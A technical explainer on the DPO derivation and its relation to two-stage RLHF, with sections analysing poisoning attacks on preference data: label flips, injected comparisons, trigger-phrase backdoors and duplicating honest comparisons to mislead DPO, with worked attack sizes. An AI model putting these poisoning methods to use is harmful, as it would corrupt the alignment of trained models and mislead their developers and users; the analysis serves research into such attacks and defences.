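# Direct preference optimization without a reward model: whether the derivation holds, and how poisoned preference data exploits it

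## How comparisons become a policy, with and without a reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a method for fitting a language model to people's preferences. Each training example is a comparison, consisting of a prompt, two responses to it, and a label showing which response an annotator preferred. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed the method in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. Standard RLHF first trains a separate reward model to score responses, then trains the language model to produce responses that score highly. DPO leaves out the reward model and fits the language model to the comparisons in one supervised step.

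Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of training data to change what a model learns. Preference data are vulnerable to it because outside annotators often write the labels and developers often reuse datasets they did not collect. Researchers have proved bounds on how many labels an attacker must change to obtain a chosen behaviour, but some of those proofs are about the reward model, which DPO does not have. Whether they also apply to DPO depends on how it is related to training with a reward model, and that relation comes from a short derivation that holds only under several conditions.

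DPO is widely used, so the question matters in practice. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) lists Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 3 and Nemotron 4 340B among the models trained with DPO or a variant. He recommends the method as a starting point for most practitioners but reports that reinforcement learning tends to reach better results. In early tests by Rafailov and colleagues on models of up to six billion parameters, GPT-4 rated DPO's summaries of Reddit posts above human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for the usual reinforcement-learning method.

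### Comparisons and the Bradley-Terry model

A preference dataset is a set of prompts $x$, each with two responses and a label that marks one response, $y_w$, as preferred to the other, $y_l$. Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless set, which Rafailov and colleagues used in their experiments, holds about 170,000 dialogues, each ending in two machine-written replies and a human label. In the ideal version of DPO, both responses come from the model about to be trained. In practice, developers reuse public data, and in many newer datasets another language model picks the preferred response. Lambert describes two open models, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, whose preference data took all its preferred responses from a large Qwen model and all its rejected ones from a much smaller Qwen model. The annotator can be a contractor, a volunteer or a piece of software, and an attacker might compromise any of them.

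To learn from such labels, both methods need a theory of where the labels come from. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from a 1952 paper by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. It supposes that every response has a hidden numerical reward $r(x,y)$ and that the chance of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

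The function $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, which turns any number into a probability. Two responses with equal rewards each win half the time. A reward gap of 1 gives the higher-reward response a 73% chance of winning, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%.

The formula depends only on differences between rewards. Adding the same amount to the rewards of all responses to a prompt therefore changes nothing, and comparisons can never reveal the absolute level of a reward. The formula also allows honest labels to disagree. With a reward gap of 1, about 27% of them favour the worse response, so a single false label cannot, on its own, be distinguished from an honest annotator's noise.

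### Two-stage RLHF

Two-stage RLHF begins by fitting a reward model to the comparisons. Developers usually take a copy of the language model and replace its output layer with one that produces a single number. They then choose its parameters to make the observed labels as probable as possible under the Bradley-Terry formula, which amounts to minimizing

$$\mathcal{L}_R(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\Big],$$

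where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over the dataset. This is logistic regression, the standard statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes, applied to differences in score.

The next stage trains the language model itself. In this literature the model is a policy, $\pi(y \mid x)$, a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. Training starts from a frozen reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the model as it stood after ordinary supervised fine-tuning, and looks for the policy that solves

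$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\big\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) term measures how far the new distribution has moved from the reference. It is the average of $\log \pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ over responses drawn from $\pi$. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the weight of this penalty against the reward, so a high $\beta$ keeps the policy close to the reference. The objective includes the penalty because a reward model is reliable only for text resembling its training data, and because without it the policy tends to collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

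This second stage takes more compute because the model must generate fresh responses throughout training, the reward model must score them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) must turn the scores into updates. It also uses unlabeled prompts, on which the policy learns from the reward model's extrapolations. InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose training method later RLHF work followed, used about 33,000 prompts for its reward model and about 31,000 more for reinforcement learning.

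### Deriving DPO

DPO starts from the same penalized objective and solves it on paper. Fix one prompt $x$ and, for the moment, allow $\pi$ to be any probability distribution over responses. Writing out the KL term puts everything under one average:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[r(x,y) - \beta\,\big(\log\pi(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximum into a minimum without changing where it lies:

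$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} - \frac{1}{\beta}r(x,y)\Big].$$

Now $r/\beta$ is the logarithm of $\exp(r/\beta)$, so it can move into the denominator of the fraction. The denominator is then $\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(r/\beta)$, which is positive but does not sum to one. Dividing it by its own total makes it a proper distribution. Call the total $Z(x)$ and the distribution $\pi^*$:

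$$Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad \pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The objective becomes

$$\min_{\pi}\;\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\big\|\,\pi^*(\cdot\mid x)\big) - \log Z(x)\Big].$$

The normalizer $Z(x)$ does not depend on $\pi$. A KL divergence is never negative, and it equals zero only when its two distributions are the same. The best policy is therefore $\pi^*$, which is the reference policy with each response reweighted by $\exp(\text{reward}/\beta)$.

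Suppose, for example, that a prompt has three possible responses with reference probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards 0, 1 and 2. With $\beta=1$, the normalizer is about 2.79 and the optimal policy gives the responses probabilities of about 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53. Halving $\beta$ to 0.5 raises the third response's probability to 0.80 and lowers the first's to 0.04.

This much was known before DPO, and by itself it helps little, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every text the model could write. Rafailov and colleagues ran the formula backwards. Write $h_\pi(x,y)$ for the log-ratio of a policy $\pi$, meaning the logarithm of $\pi(y\mid x)$ divided by $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$. Taking logarithms of the formula for $\pi^*$ and solving for the reward gives

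$$r(x,y)=\beta\,h_{\pi^*}(x,y)+\beta\log Z(x).$$

Any reward can thus be read off from the policy that is optimal for it, apart from a term that depends only on the prompt. And the Bradley-Terry model ignores such terms. In the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, $\beta\log Z(x)$ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and cancels:

$$p(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\Big(\beta\,h_{\pi^*}(x,y_1)-\beta\,h_{\pi^*}(x,y_2)\Big).$$

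In the three-response case, the original rewards were 0, 1 and 2, and the log-ratios at $\beta=1$ are about $-1.03$, $-0.03$ and $0.97$. Each log-ratio is its reward minus the same constant, $\log Z(x)$, so the differences between responses are unchanged.

Up to this point every line is an identity. The last move is statistical: put the model being trained, $\pi_\theta$ with parameters $\theta$, in the place of the unknown optimum, and choose the parameters that make the observed labels most probable. The result is the DPO loss,

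$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,h_{\pi_\theta}(x,y_w)-\beta\,h_{\pi_\theta}(x,y_l)\Big)\Big].$$

Computing the DPO loss takes four probabilities per pair of responses, two from the model being trained and two from the frozen one, with no sampling and no sum over all possible texts.

The quantity $\hat r_\theta(x,y)=\beta\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ is the implicit reward. Substituting it for $r$ in the reward-model loss $\mathcal{L}_R$ gives the DPO loss exactly. Rafailov and colleagues proved that every reward function is equivalent to one of this form, provided that the reference policy gives every response some probability and that the policy can be any distribution. Two reward functions are equivalent if their difference depends only on the prompt, and equivalent reward functions predict the same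 preferences and have the same optimal policy. Each group of equivalent reward functions contains exactly one implicit reward, the one whose normalizer equals 1.

The argument that the two losses match does not require honest labels. Suppose the reward model can represent any reward, the policy can represent any distribution, and the loss has a single minimum up to reward shifts that depend only on the prompt. Then two-stage RLHF and DPO produce the same policy from the same dataset, corrupted or clean. The Bradley-Terry assumption is what makes that policy the right one. In this idealized setting, any theorem about the policy an attacker can obtain through one method also holds for the other.

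### What a training step does

The gradient of the loss, the direction in which the parameters change most steeply, shows how individual pairs pull on the model:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\,\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\,\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

Training moves against the gradient, so each step raises the log-probability of the preferred response relative to the other. The sigmoid in front is a weight between 0 and 1. At the start of training the policy equals the reference, so all implicit rewards are zero and every pair has a weight of one half. The weight is 0.12 when the preferred response's implicit reward is ahead by 2, and 0.88 when it is behind by 2. Pairs that the model ranks opposite to their labels therefore get the most weight, and pairs it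 already ranks correctly get less as the gap grows. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without the weight could make the model degenerate into useless text.

A drawback of this weighting is that a falsely labeled pair receives a weight near 1 when the model otherwise ranks the pair correctly.

An appendix to the original paper prints this gradient with the two responses swapped inside the sigmoid, which would put the most weight on the pairs the model already ranks correctly by the widest margin. The main text has the correct form, and Lambert's line-by-line rederivation agrees with it. The error doesn't affect the loss or the published code.

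### What DPO removes and what it keeps

DPO has no separate reward model, but it still makes use of rewards. Lambert writes that it is "learning a reward model at its core" and calls the contrary view a common misunderstanding. In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Azar, Rowland and colleagues write that RLHF relies on two approximations. The first is that a numerical reward for each response can stand in for pairwise preferences. The second is that a reward model fitted to collected data will generalize to the new responses that the policy produces during training. DPO avoids the second because it never uses a reward model to score new text, but it still depends fully on the assumption that a reward generated the labels.

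In two-stage RLHF, an attacker's false labels corrupt the reward model, which a developer could in principle inspect and test before training a policy on it. DPO trains the policy directly on those labels, so a developer can still compute implicit rewards from the model, but only after training.

### The assumptions behind the derivation

The derivation uses five assumptions, and each is something that an attacker could work on.

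| Assumption | Where the derivation uses it | What an attacker could do |
|---|---|---|
| One reward generated all the labels, through the Bradley-Terry formula | Turning a reward difference into a preference probability | Change labels until a different reward fits them best |
| The policy class contains the optimum | Minimizing over all distributions | Change how often each pair appears, which shifts the compromise that a limited model reaches |
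| The reference policy gives every response some probability | Dividing by $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ | Supply responses that the reference policy almost never produces, where log-ratios can swing widely |
| The compared pairs cover enough responses | Going from fitted pairs to a whole policy | Add pairs on prompts that the honest data leave empty |
| Training reaches the exact minimum | Treating the trained model as the optimum | Aim at the policy where training stops, which may differ from the minimum |

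Real labels strain the Bradley-Terry assumption even without an attacker. If one response always beats another, only an infinite reward gap fits the data. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains that under DPO the gap between the two log-ratios then grows without limit, and $\beta$ becomes less effective at keeping the policy close to the reference policy. This can easily happen, since a pair labelled only once has a response that wins every recorded comparison. An attacker who controls all the labels on a pair can produce the same effect and choose which response wins.

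Of the derivation's assumptions, language models most clearly violate the one about the policy class. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, point out that the closed-form solution needs a "tabular" class, one with a freely adjustable probability for every response to every prompt. A neural network has far fewer parameters than there are possible prompt-response pairs, so its implicit rewards cover only a small part of the space of possible rewards. They show that if the true reward lies in that part, DPO with unlimited data finds the same policy as two-stage RLHF. Otherwise the model is misspecified, and the policy DPO finds depends on how many times each pair of responses was compared.

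A language model gives every possible next word some probability, so the full-support condition holds formally. But an unusual response can have such a tiny probability that its log-ratio can change enormously before the response becomes likely enough for anyone to see. When no suitable fine-tuned model is available to serve as the reference policy, Rafailov and colleagues recommend making one by training on the preferred responses in the preference dataset. A poisoned pair then affects first the reference policy and later the DPO loss.

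Coverage is harder to establish because the loss constrains only differences between responses that someone compared. Lambert notes that DPO often lowers the probability of both responses in a pair, the rejected one further, and that the lost probability may shift to behaviour absent from the data. Theorists usually address this gap by assuming that rewards have a particular structure. In *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025) describe each response by a fixed list of numerical features and take the reward to be a weighted sum of them. They then assume that two rewards which agree on every pair in the dataset agree everywhere, up to a shift for each prompt. That normally holds when comparisons outnumber features, and it held for the language-model features in their experiments. The assumption simplifies proofs, but it also means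 that labels on one set of responses, including false labels, determine the rewards of responses that no annotator saw.

Whether the loss can be minimized exactly depends partly on how it is written. In *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) add a term $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta_{\text{ref}}\rVert^2$ to the plain DPO loss, which penalizes moving the parameters away from those of the reference policy. For the simple policies they study, this makes the loss strongly convex, meaning it curves upward everywhere at some minimum rate $m$ and so has one lowest point. If the gradient at the attacker's chosen parameters then has length at most $\varepsilon$, the trained parameters end up within $\varepsilon/m$ of them. There is no such guarantee for a large neural network.

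### What an attacker can do

Poisoning attacks on preference data differ mainly in which parts of the dataset the attacker can touch.

A label flip swaps which of two existing responses counts as preferred and leaves the prompt and both texts alone. Kusaka and colleagues consider this the most realistic case, since it needs no more access than an ordinary annotator has. Yang and colleagues state the attacker's task as an optimization problem. Let $z$ be a list of zeros and ones, with a one for each flipped comparison, let $\pi^\dagger$ be the target policy that the attacker wants training to produce, and let $\hat\pi(z)$ be the policy that training does produce after the flips. The attacker solves

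$$\min_{z\in\{0,1\}^n}\;\lVert z\rVert_0\quad\text{subject to}\quad\big\lVert\hat\pi(z)-\pi^\dagger\big\rVert_1\le\varepsilon,$$

where $\lVert z\rVert_0$ counts the flips and $\varepsilon$ is the tolerated error. A variant caps the number of flips at a budget $K$. Kusaka and colleagues measure cost in nearly the same way but let the attacker adjust the *probability* of each label continuously, an idealization that they acknowledge and test against real, finite data.

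In an injection attack, the attacker adds new comparisons, choosing both the prompts and the responses. This is more powerful than flipping labels in most respects, because the attacker is not limited to the pairs already in the dataset. However, injection leaves the honest data in place, so if the attacker adds a reversed copy of an existing pair, the original label remains alongside the false one, whereas flipping would replace it.

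An attacker can use a trigger phrase to try to create a backdoor, an unwanted behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains the phrase, so that the model looks normal in ordinary testing. The attacker adds the trigger to some prompts and arranges for the preferred responses to those prompts to show the behaviour. This requires writing or editing prompts, which an annotator who can only set labels cannot do.

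An attacker can manipulate the dataset without false labels by selecting which honest comparisons enter it, or how many copies of each. Checking individual labels would not detect this. The selection changes the comparison frequencies, which matter under misspecification. Gopalan and colleagues write about honest data and do not discuss attackers, but their result implies that such selection can change what DPO learns.

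Kusaka and colleagues assume that the attacker can read the whole labelled dataset, and Yang and colleagues' optimization requires $\beta$ and the features of every comparison. Real annotators usually see only their own share of the work, so the minimum attack sizes computed this way describe a worst case for the defender. All of these attackers can target only policies that the victim's model can represent.

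### Two questions in one

Whether poisoning proofs "still hold" for DPO is partly a question about algebra and partly a question about attacks. Each algebraic step from the penalized objective to the loss is valid under the stated assumptions, and $Z(x)$ cancels exactly for any two responses to the same prompt. However, an actual language model may not satisfy those assumptions.

Whether attack guarantees carry over has to be settled theorem by theorem, because real policies fall outside the idealized setting in which everything transfers. Most of the theorems concern log-linear policies, whose log-probabilities are a weighted sum of fixed features plus a normalizing constant. If $\psi(x,y)$ is the feature list and the reference policy belongs to the same class, the constants cancel within a pair, and the expression inside DPO's sigmoid reduces to

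$$\beta\,\big(\psi(x,y_w)-\psi(x,y_l)\big)^{\top}(\theta-\theta_{\text{ref}}).$$

A reward model that is linear in fixed features produces an expression of the same form, with its own weights in place of $\beta(\theta-\theta_{\text{ref}})$. Both are logistic regressions on feature differences, so a proof that uses only this form applies to both methods after a change of symbols. A new argument is needed to carry over a proof that relies on something the reward model has and the policy lacks, such as different features or a second stage on unlabelled prompts.

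The two theoretical papers on label flips connect reward models and DPO in opposite directions. Kusaka and colleagues prove their results for the reward model and extend them to DPO by arguing that the two methods have the same optimal policy, which is true only when the policy class is rich enough. Yang and colleagues start with the DPO loss for log-linear policies, then show that a linear reward model responds to a flipped label in a similar way.

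## When the two routes give different policies

Under idealized conditions, DPO and two-stage RLHF reach the same policy from the same dataset, even a poisoned one. Azar and colleagues prove this without assuming Bradley-Terry labels. Their proof requires a policy class that includes every distribution over responses and a reward-model loss that reaches its minimum at finite rewards. That minimum determines a single policy only if the comparisons also connect all the responses to each prompt, directly or through intermediate responses. Language models trained on real preference data generally meet none of these conditions, so the two methods can produce different policies.

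### A policy class that cannot express the reward

When the policy class is limited, DPO settles on a compromise. Gopalan and colleagues work out which one it reaches with unlimited honest data. Let $n_{x,y,y'}$ be the number of times annotators compared responses $y$ and $y'$ to prompt $x$. Let $p^*_{x,y,y'}$ be the true probability that $y$ wins and $p^{r}_{x,y,y'}$ the probability under a candidate reward $r$. The implicit reward that DPO finds is

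$$\hat r=\arg\min_{r\in\mathcal R}\;\sum_{x,y,y'} n_{x,y,y'}\;\mathrm{KL}\big(p^*_{x,y,y'}\,\big\|\,p^{r}_{x,y,y'}\big),$$

where $\mathcal R$ is the set of implicit rewards that the policy class can express, and each KL term compares two biased coins. In geometric terms, DPO projects the true reward onto $\mathcal R$. If the true reward lies outside $\mathcal R$, a better fit on one pair costs a worse fit on another, and the counts determine which pairs the policy fits well.

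Their example has one prompt and three responses with true rewards 1, 2 and 0, so response 2 is the best. The policy has a single parameter $t$:

$$\pi_t=\frac{(e^{t},\;e^{-t},\;1)}{1+e^{t}+e^{-t}}.$$

The reference policy has $t=0$ and gives each response a third of the probability. Raising $t$ above 0 makes response 1 the most likely, followed by response 3 and then response 2. Lowering it below 0 reverses the order. No value of $t$ makes both good responses, 1 and 2, more likely than the bad one, response 3.

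With $a=\beta t$, the implicit reward of response 1 exceeds that of response 2 by $2a$ and that of response 3 by $a$, so the reward of response 3 exceeds that of response 2 by $a$. Honest annotators mostly prefer 1 to 3, which pulls $a$ up. They also mostly prefer 2 to 1 and 2 to 3, and both pull $a$ down.

Gopalan and colleagues show that DPO moves the wrong way if the comparisons between 1 and 3 greatly outnumber the others. They do not say by how much, but the slope of the loss at $a=0$ gives the answer. Under the Bradley-Terry model, response 1 beats response 2 with probability 0.269, response 1 beats response 3 with probability 0.731, and response 2 beats response 3 with probability 0.881. The slope is therefore

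$$2n_{12}(0.5-0.269)-n_{13}(0.731-0.5)+n_{23}(0.881-0.5)\approx 0.462\,n_{12}-0.231\,n_{13}+0.381\,n_{23}.$$

The loss is convex in $a$, so its minimum is at a positive $a$ exactly when this slope is negative. If annotators compare the other two pairs equally often, the slope is negative when they compare 1 with 3 more than $0.843/0.231\approx3.65$ times as often as either of those pairs.

| Comparisons of 1 with 3, relative to each other pair | Fitted $a$ | Policy at $\beta=1$ (responses 1, 2, 3) | Average true reward |
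|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.43 | 0.21, 0.48, 0.31 | 1.17 |
| 3.65 | 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.47, 0.21, 0.32 | 0.90 |

With ten times as many comparisons of 1 with 3, DPO leaves the model worse than before training, even with unlimited data and no poisoned labels.

Two-stage RLHF avoids this if its reward model can give each response its own score. Such a model can match all three win probabilities at once, with rewards 1, 2 and 0 plus a constant, so the counts don't matter as long as annotators compared every pair. The reinforcement-learning stage then chooses $t$. The average true reward under $\pi_t$ is

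$$1+\frac{e^{-t}-1}{1+e^{t}+e^{-t}},$$

which is below 1 for every positive $t$. The KL penalty can only make a positive $t$ less attractive. At $t=0$ the objective rises as $t$ falls, so the optimum has a negative $t$ for every value of $\beta$. With $\beta=1$ it is about $-1$, and response 2 gets 66% of the probability.

The paper does not draw this conclusion, but its example implies that duplicating honest comparisons is enough to attack DPO here. If a dataset holds 100 comparisons of each pair, adding 265 copies of comparisons between responses 1 and 3, with wins and losses in their original proportions, makes DPO rank response 1 above response 2. A sufficiently flexible reward model would be unaffected. Copying only the comparisons that response 1 won would mislead the reward model as well, because it would change the observed win rate.

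Gopalan and colleagues also propose a correction, AuxDPO, based on what the reinforcement-learning stage ignores. When $\beta$ is large and the policy stays near the reference, adding the same amount to the rewards of responses 1 and 2 does not change the best $t$ in the example. The true reward can therefore be split into two parts:

$$(1,\,2,\,0)=(-0.5,\,0.5,\,0)+(1.5,\,1.5,\,0).$$

The policy can express $(-0.5,0.5,0)$, and $(1.5,1.5,0)$ has no effect on reinforcement learning. AuxDPO adds variables to the loss that absorb $(1.5,1.5,0)$ during training. All three comparisons then fit exactly, the counts no longer affect the result, and $t$ settles near $-1/(2\beta)$, as it would under two-stage RLHF. On a real dataset, the method adds one variable for each response in each pair, and a penalty confines these variables to directions that do not affect the reinforcement-learning stage.

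One experiment trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and measured its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. Accuracy was 25.4% before training, 27.1% after DPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. DPO lowered the model's scores in law and history. AuxDPO's advantage was large when only the last layer or a small adapter was trained, which fits the explanation that a limited policy class hurts DPO. The experiments did not include a two-stage RLHF model, so they do not show that AuxDPO reaches the same policy as RLHF.

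### When the reward model is limited too

The example favours two-stage RLHF because it assumes an accurate reward model. Suppose instead that the reward model could express only rewards of the form $(a,-a,0)$. Its loss would then be the same function of $a$ that DPO minimizes, so training it would lead to the same compromise. Reinforcement learning would set $t=a/\beta$ and produce DPO's policy, including its mistake. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy et al., 2025) shows that, in general, the two methods agree when the reward and policy classes match.

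DPO does better if the limits are reversed, so that the policy is flexible and the reward model is restricted to $(a,-a,0)$. DPO then recovers the true ranking, while two-stage RLHF optimizes a bad reward. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi et al., 2025) shows that either method can do better, depending on whether the policy class or the reward class is too small. The table gives the most likely response under each combination when responses 1 and 3 are compared ten times as often as either other pair.

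| Reward model | Policy | Two-stage RLHF favours | DPO favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reward | Any distribution | Response 2 | Response 2 |
| Any reward | One parameter | Response 2 | Response 1 |
| One parameter | One parameter | Response 1 | Response 1 |
| One parameter | Any distribution | Response 1 | Response 2 |

It is hard to say which row describes a real language model. Developers usually build the reward model from a copy of the language model, so the two have about the same capacity. But the reward model takes a finished response and outputs one score, while the policy's log-probability is a sum over every token, so networks of equal size may not be able to represent the same rewards.

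When the trained policy and the reference policy are both log-linear and the reward model is linear in the same features, the policy class matches the reward class. DPO and RLHF then have the same optimum, even when neither class can represent the true reward, and duplicating comparisons would shift both policies equally.

### Labels that all favour one response

Even when the reward and policy classes match, the two routes can give different policies if one response in a pair wins every recorded comparison and nothing else in the data limits how far its reward can rise above the other's, because the loss then has no minimum at finite rewards. Such unanimous results are common even for pairs with several labels. If annotators prefer one response 80% of the time, three labels will all favour it 51% of the time.

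In theory, a reward model has the same problem as DPO. Azar and colleagues argue that real reward models avoid it because they underfit. Developers regularize the reward model, so it produces a finite gap where fitting the data exactly would require an infinite one. A finite gap $g$ can multiply the odds between two responses by at most $e^{g/\beta}$, so the KL penalty still limits how far the policy moves from the reference policy. With a gap of 3 and $\beta=1$, an even split between two responses becomes 95% to 5%, while DPO trained to its limit would reach 100%. Omitting the reward model therefore removes regularization that helped keep the policy near the reference, although nobody had designed it to do so.

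"A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences" tests DPO on a tiny policy over three responses. The dataset had one comparison of each pair, and the labels formed a consistent ranking. After 18,000 training steps, DPO had put almost all the probability on the top response at every penalty strength tested. The paper proposes an alternative, identity preference optimization (IPO), which replaces DPO's log-sigmoid with a squared error. The error is smallest when the log-ratios of the two responses differ by $1/(2\beta)$, so the loss has a finite target even if the labels are unanimous. For two responses that start out equally likely, IPO gives the winner 62% of the probability at $\beta=1$ and 99.3% at $\beta=0.1$.

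The experiments support the claim about DPO, but they include no reward model, so they don't test the claim that two-stage RLHF is more robust. That claim depends on how developers usually train reward models, and a developer who trained one until its scores diverged would lose the benefit. Azar and colleagues also note that early stopping can restrain DPO. DPO runs often make only one pass through the data, so they end far from the limit that the theory describes.

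### Responses that nobody compared

The DPO loss also does not constrain the policy on responses missing from the data. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Importance of Online Data* that this is a basic difference between the two methods. The usual argument that they are equivalent assumes the implicit reward is correct for every response, but supervised learning can at best make it accurate on average over responses like those in the dataset.

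Coverage can be measured by the ratio $\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$, assuming the compared responses came from the reference policy. Global coverage means that this ratio stays below some constant $C$ for every policy. Local coverage requires a bound only for policies within a given KL distance of the reference. If global coverage holds and the implicit reward has mean squared error $\varepsilon$ on the reference policy's responses, DPO's policy falls short of the best achievable objective by an amount of order $C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$.

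DPO has no such guarantee without global coverage. The paper's counterexample has three possible responses, of which the reference policy produces only two. Suppose the implicit rewards of those two are both too low by $\sqrt\varepsilon$. Each then has its probability under the optimal policy multiplied by $e^{-\sqrt\varepsilon/\beta}$, and the lost probability goes to the response that no annotator saw. If $\sqrt\varepsilon$ and $\beta$ are both 0.1, the unseen response gets 63% of the probability. The KL divergence from the reference is then infinite, but the DPO loss has no term that measures it.

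Two-stage RLHF computes its KL penalty on the policy's own samples, so it penalizes the policy for producing the unseen response. Song and colleagues prove that if the reward model's scores stay between $-R$ and $R$, the trained policy's KL divergence from the reference is at most $2R/\beta$. Local coverage is then enough for a performance guarantee. This result needs the bound on the scores, because if the reward model gave the unseen response an infinite score, reinforcement learning would also train the policy to produce it. In practice, developers commonly clip or normalize rewards.

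These results compare theoretical guarantees and don't predict what a training run will do. Gopalan and colleagues object that it is unclear whether DPO could output the counterexample's policy. For a language model, $C$ is finite but enormous, since it must be at least one divided by the probability of the least likely response. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the constant for local coverage can also be very large.

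Global coverage ensures that a good fit on the data gives a good policy, but the policy class determines whether a good fit is possible. This is why the two papers only seem to disagree about whether global coverage is sufficient for DPO. In the three-response example of Gopalan and colleagues, the reference policy is uniform, so global coverage holds with $C=3$, and DPO still goes wrong. The guarantee from Song and colleagues is useful only if the error $\varepsilon$ is small, and in this example no value of $t$ brings the mean squared error below 0.5, even after the best constant shift.

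Song and colleagues tested their explanation by adding a KL penalty on fresh samples, which DPO lacks. Their hybrid method learns preferences from the fixed dataset, as DPO does, but also generates responses during training and uses them to penalize divergence from the reference model. With a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained to summarize Reddit posts, the hybrid reduced the KL divergence from DPO's 69 to 49 and raised the win rate, as judged by GPT-4, from 44.4% to 50.5%. On Llama 3 8B Instruct, DPO lowered the average score on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, from 8.10 to 7.75, while the hybrid scored 8.09. The penalty on fresh samples appears to account for part of the difference between DPO and PPO, although the hybrid's win rate on summaries remained below PPO's.

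Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, stress that DPO and two-stage RLHF share the weakness of treating the fitted reward as exact. Both methods favour a response with a slightly higher estimated reward than another, even if that estimate is much less certain. They also point out that UltraFeedback contains responses from proprietary models such as GPT-4, whose probabilities outsiders cannot compute. For a smaller model trained on such data, the assumption that the responses came from its own reference policy is false.

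Coverage also helps explain why DPO often makes even the preferred response in a pair less likely. Razin and colleagues (2024) study this effect, called likelihood displacement, in *Unintentional Unalignment*. The loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' log-ratios, so it can fall even as the preferred response becomes less likely.

Song and colleagues use a small log-linear policy to show how this can be useful. Three responses have the features $(1,0)$, $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ and $(0,1)$, and the reference policy gives each a probability of one third. If annotators compare only the first two and prefer the second, each gradient step moves the policy's weights in the direction $(-\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$. This lowers the first response's score, leaves the second's unchanged and raises the third's by as much as the first's fell. Once the first and third scores have each moved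 by 1, the probabilities are 9%, 24% and 67%, so the preferred response has become less likely and only the response that nobody compared has become more likely.

If the true reward is linear in these features, the third response is the best and the policy has generalized correctly; otherwise, DPO has promoted a response without evidence. A reward model that was linear in the same features would extrapolate in the same way, so likelihood displacement alone does not distinguish the two methods. However, likelihood displacement means that labels on two harmless responses could promote a third that is not in the dataset, so someone checking the data would not find it.

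### Does the reference policy have to rank pairs correctly?

*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) claims that the equivalence depends on a further condition on the reference policy. Let $\delta_\pi=\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\log\pi(y_l\mid x)$, which is positive when a policy favours the preferred response. According to the paper's theorem, DPO and RLHF optimize equivalent objectives if and only if $\delta_{\pi^*}$ is positive for every pair in the dataset, where $\pi^*$ is the optimal RLHF policy. The value of $\delta_{\pi^*}$ is $\delta$ for the reference policy plus the reward gap between the two responses divided by $\beta$. If the reference policy favours the worse response strongly enough, $\delta_{\pi^*}$ is negative and the optimal RLHF policy favours the worse response too.

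The theorem does not hold as stated. According to an appendix to the paper itself, the substitution used to derive DPO is valid whatever the sign of $\delta_{\pi^*}$. Take a prompt with two responses, where the reference policy gives the better one a probability of only 0.1, the reward gap is 1 and $\beta=1$. The optimal RLHF policy raises that probability to 0.23, so the condition fails. But if annotators label the pair many times, the better response wins 73% of the comparisons, and the DPO loss is also smallest at 0.23, so the two methods give the same policy.

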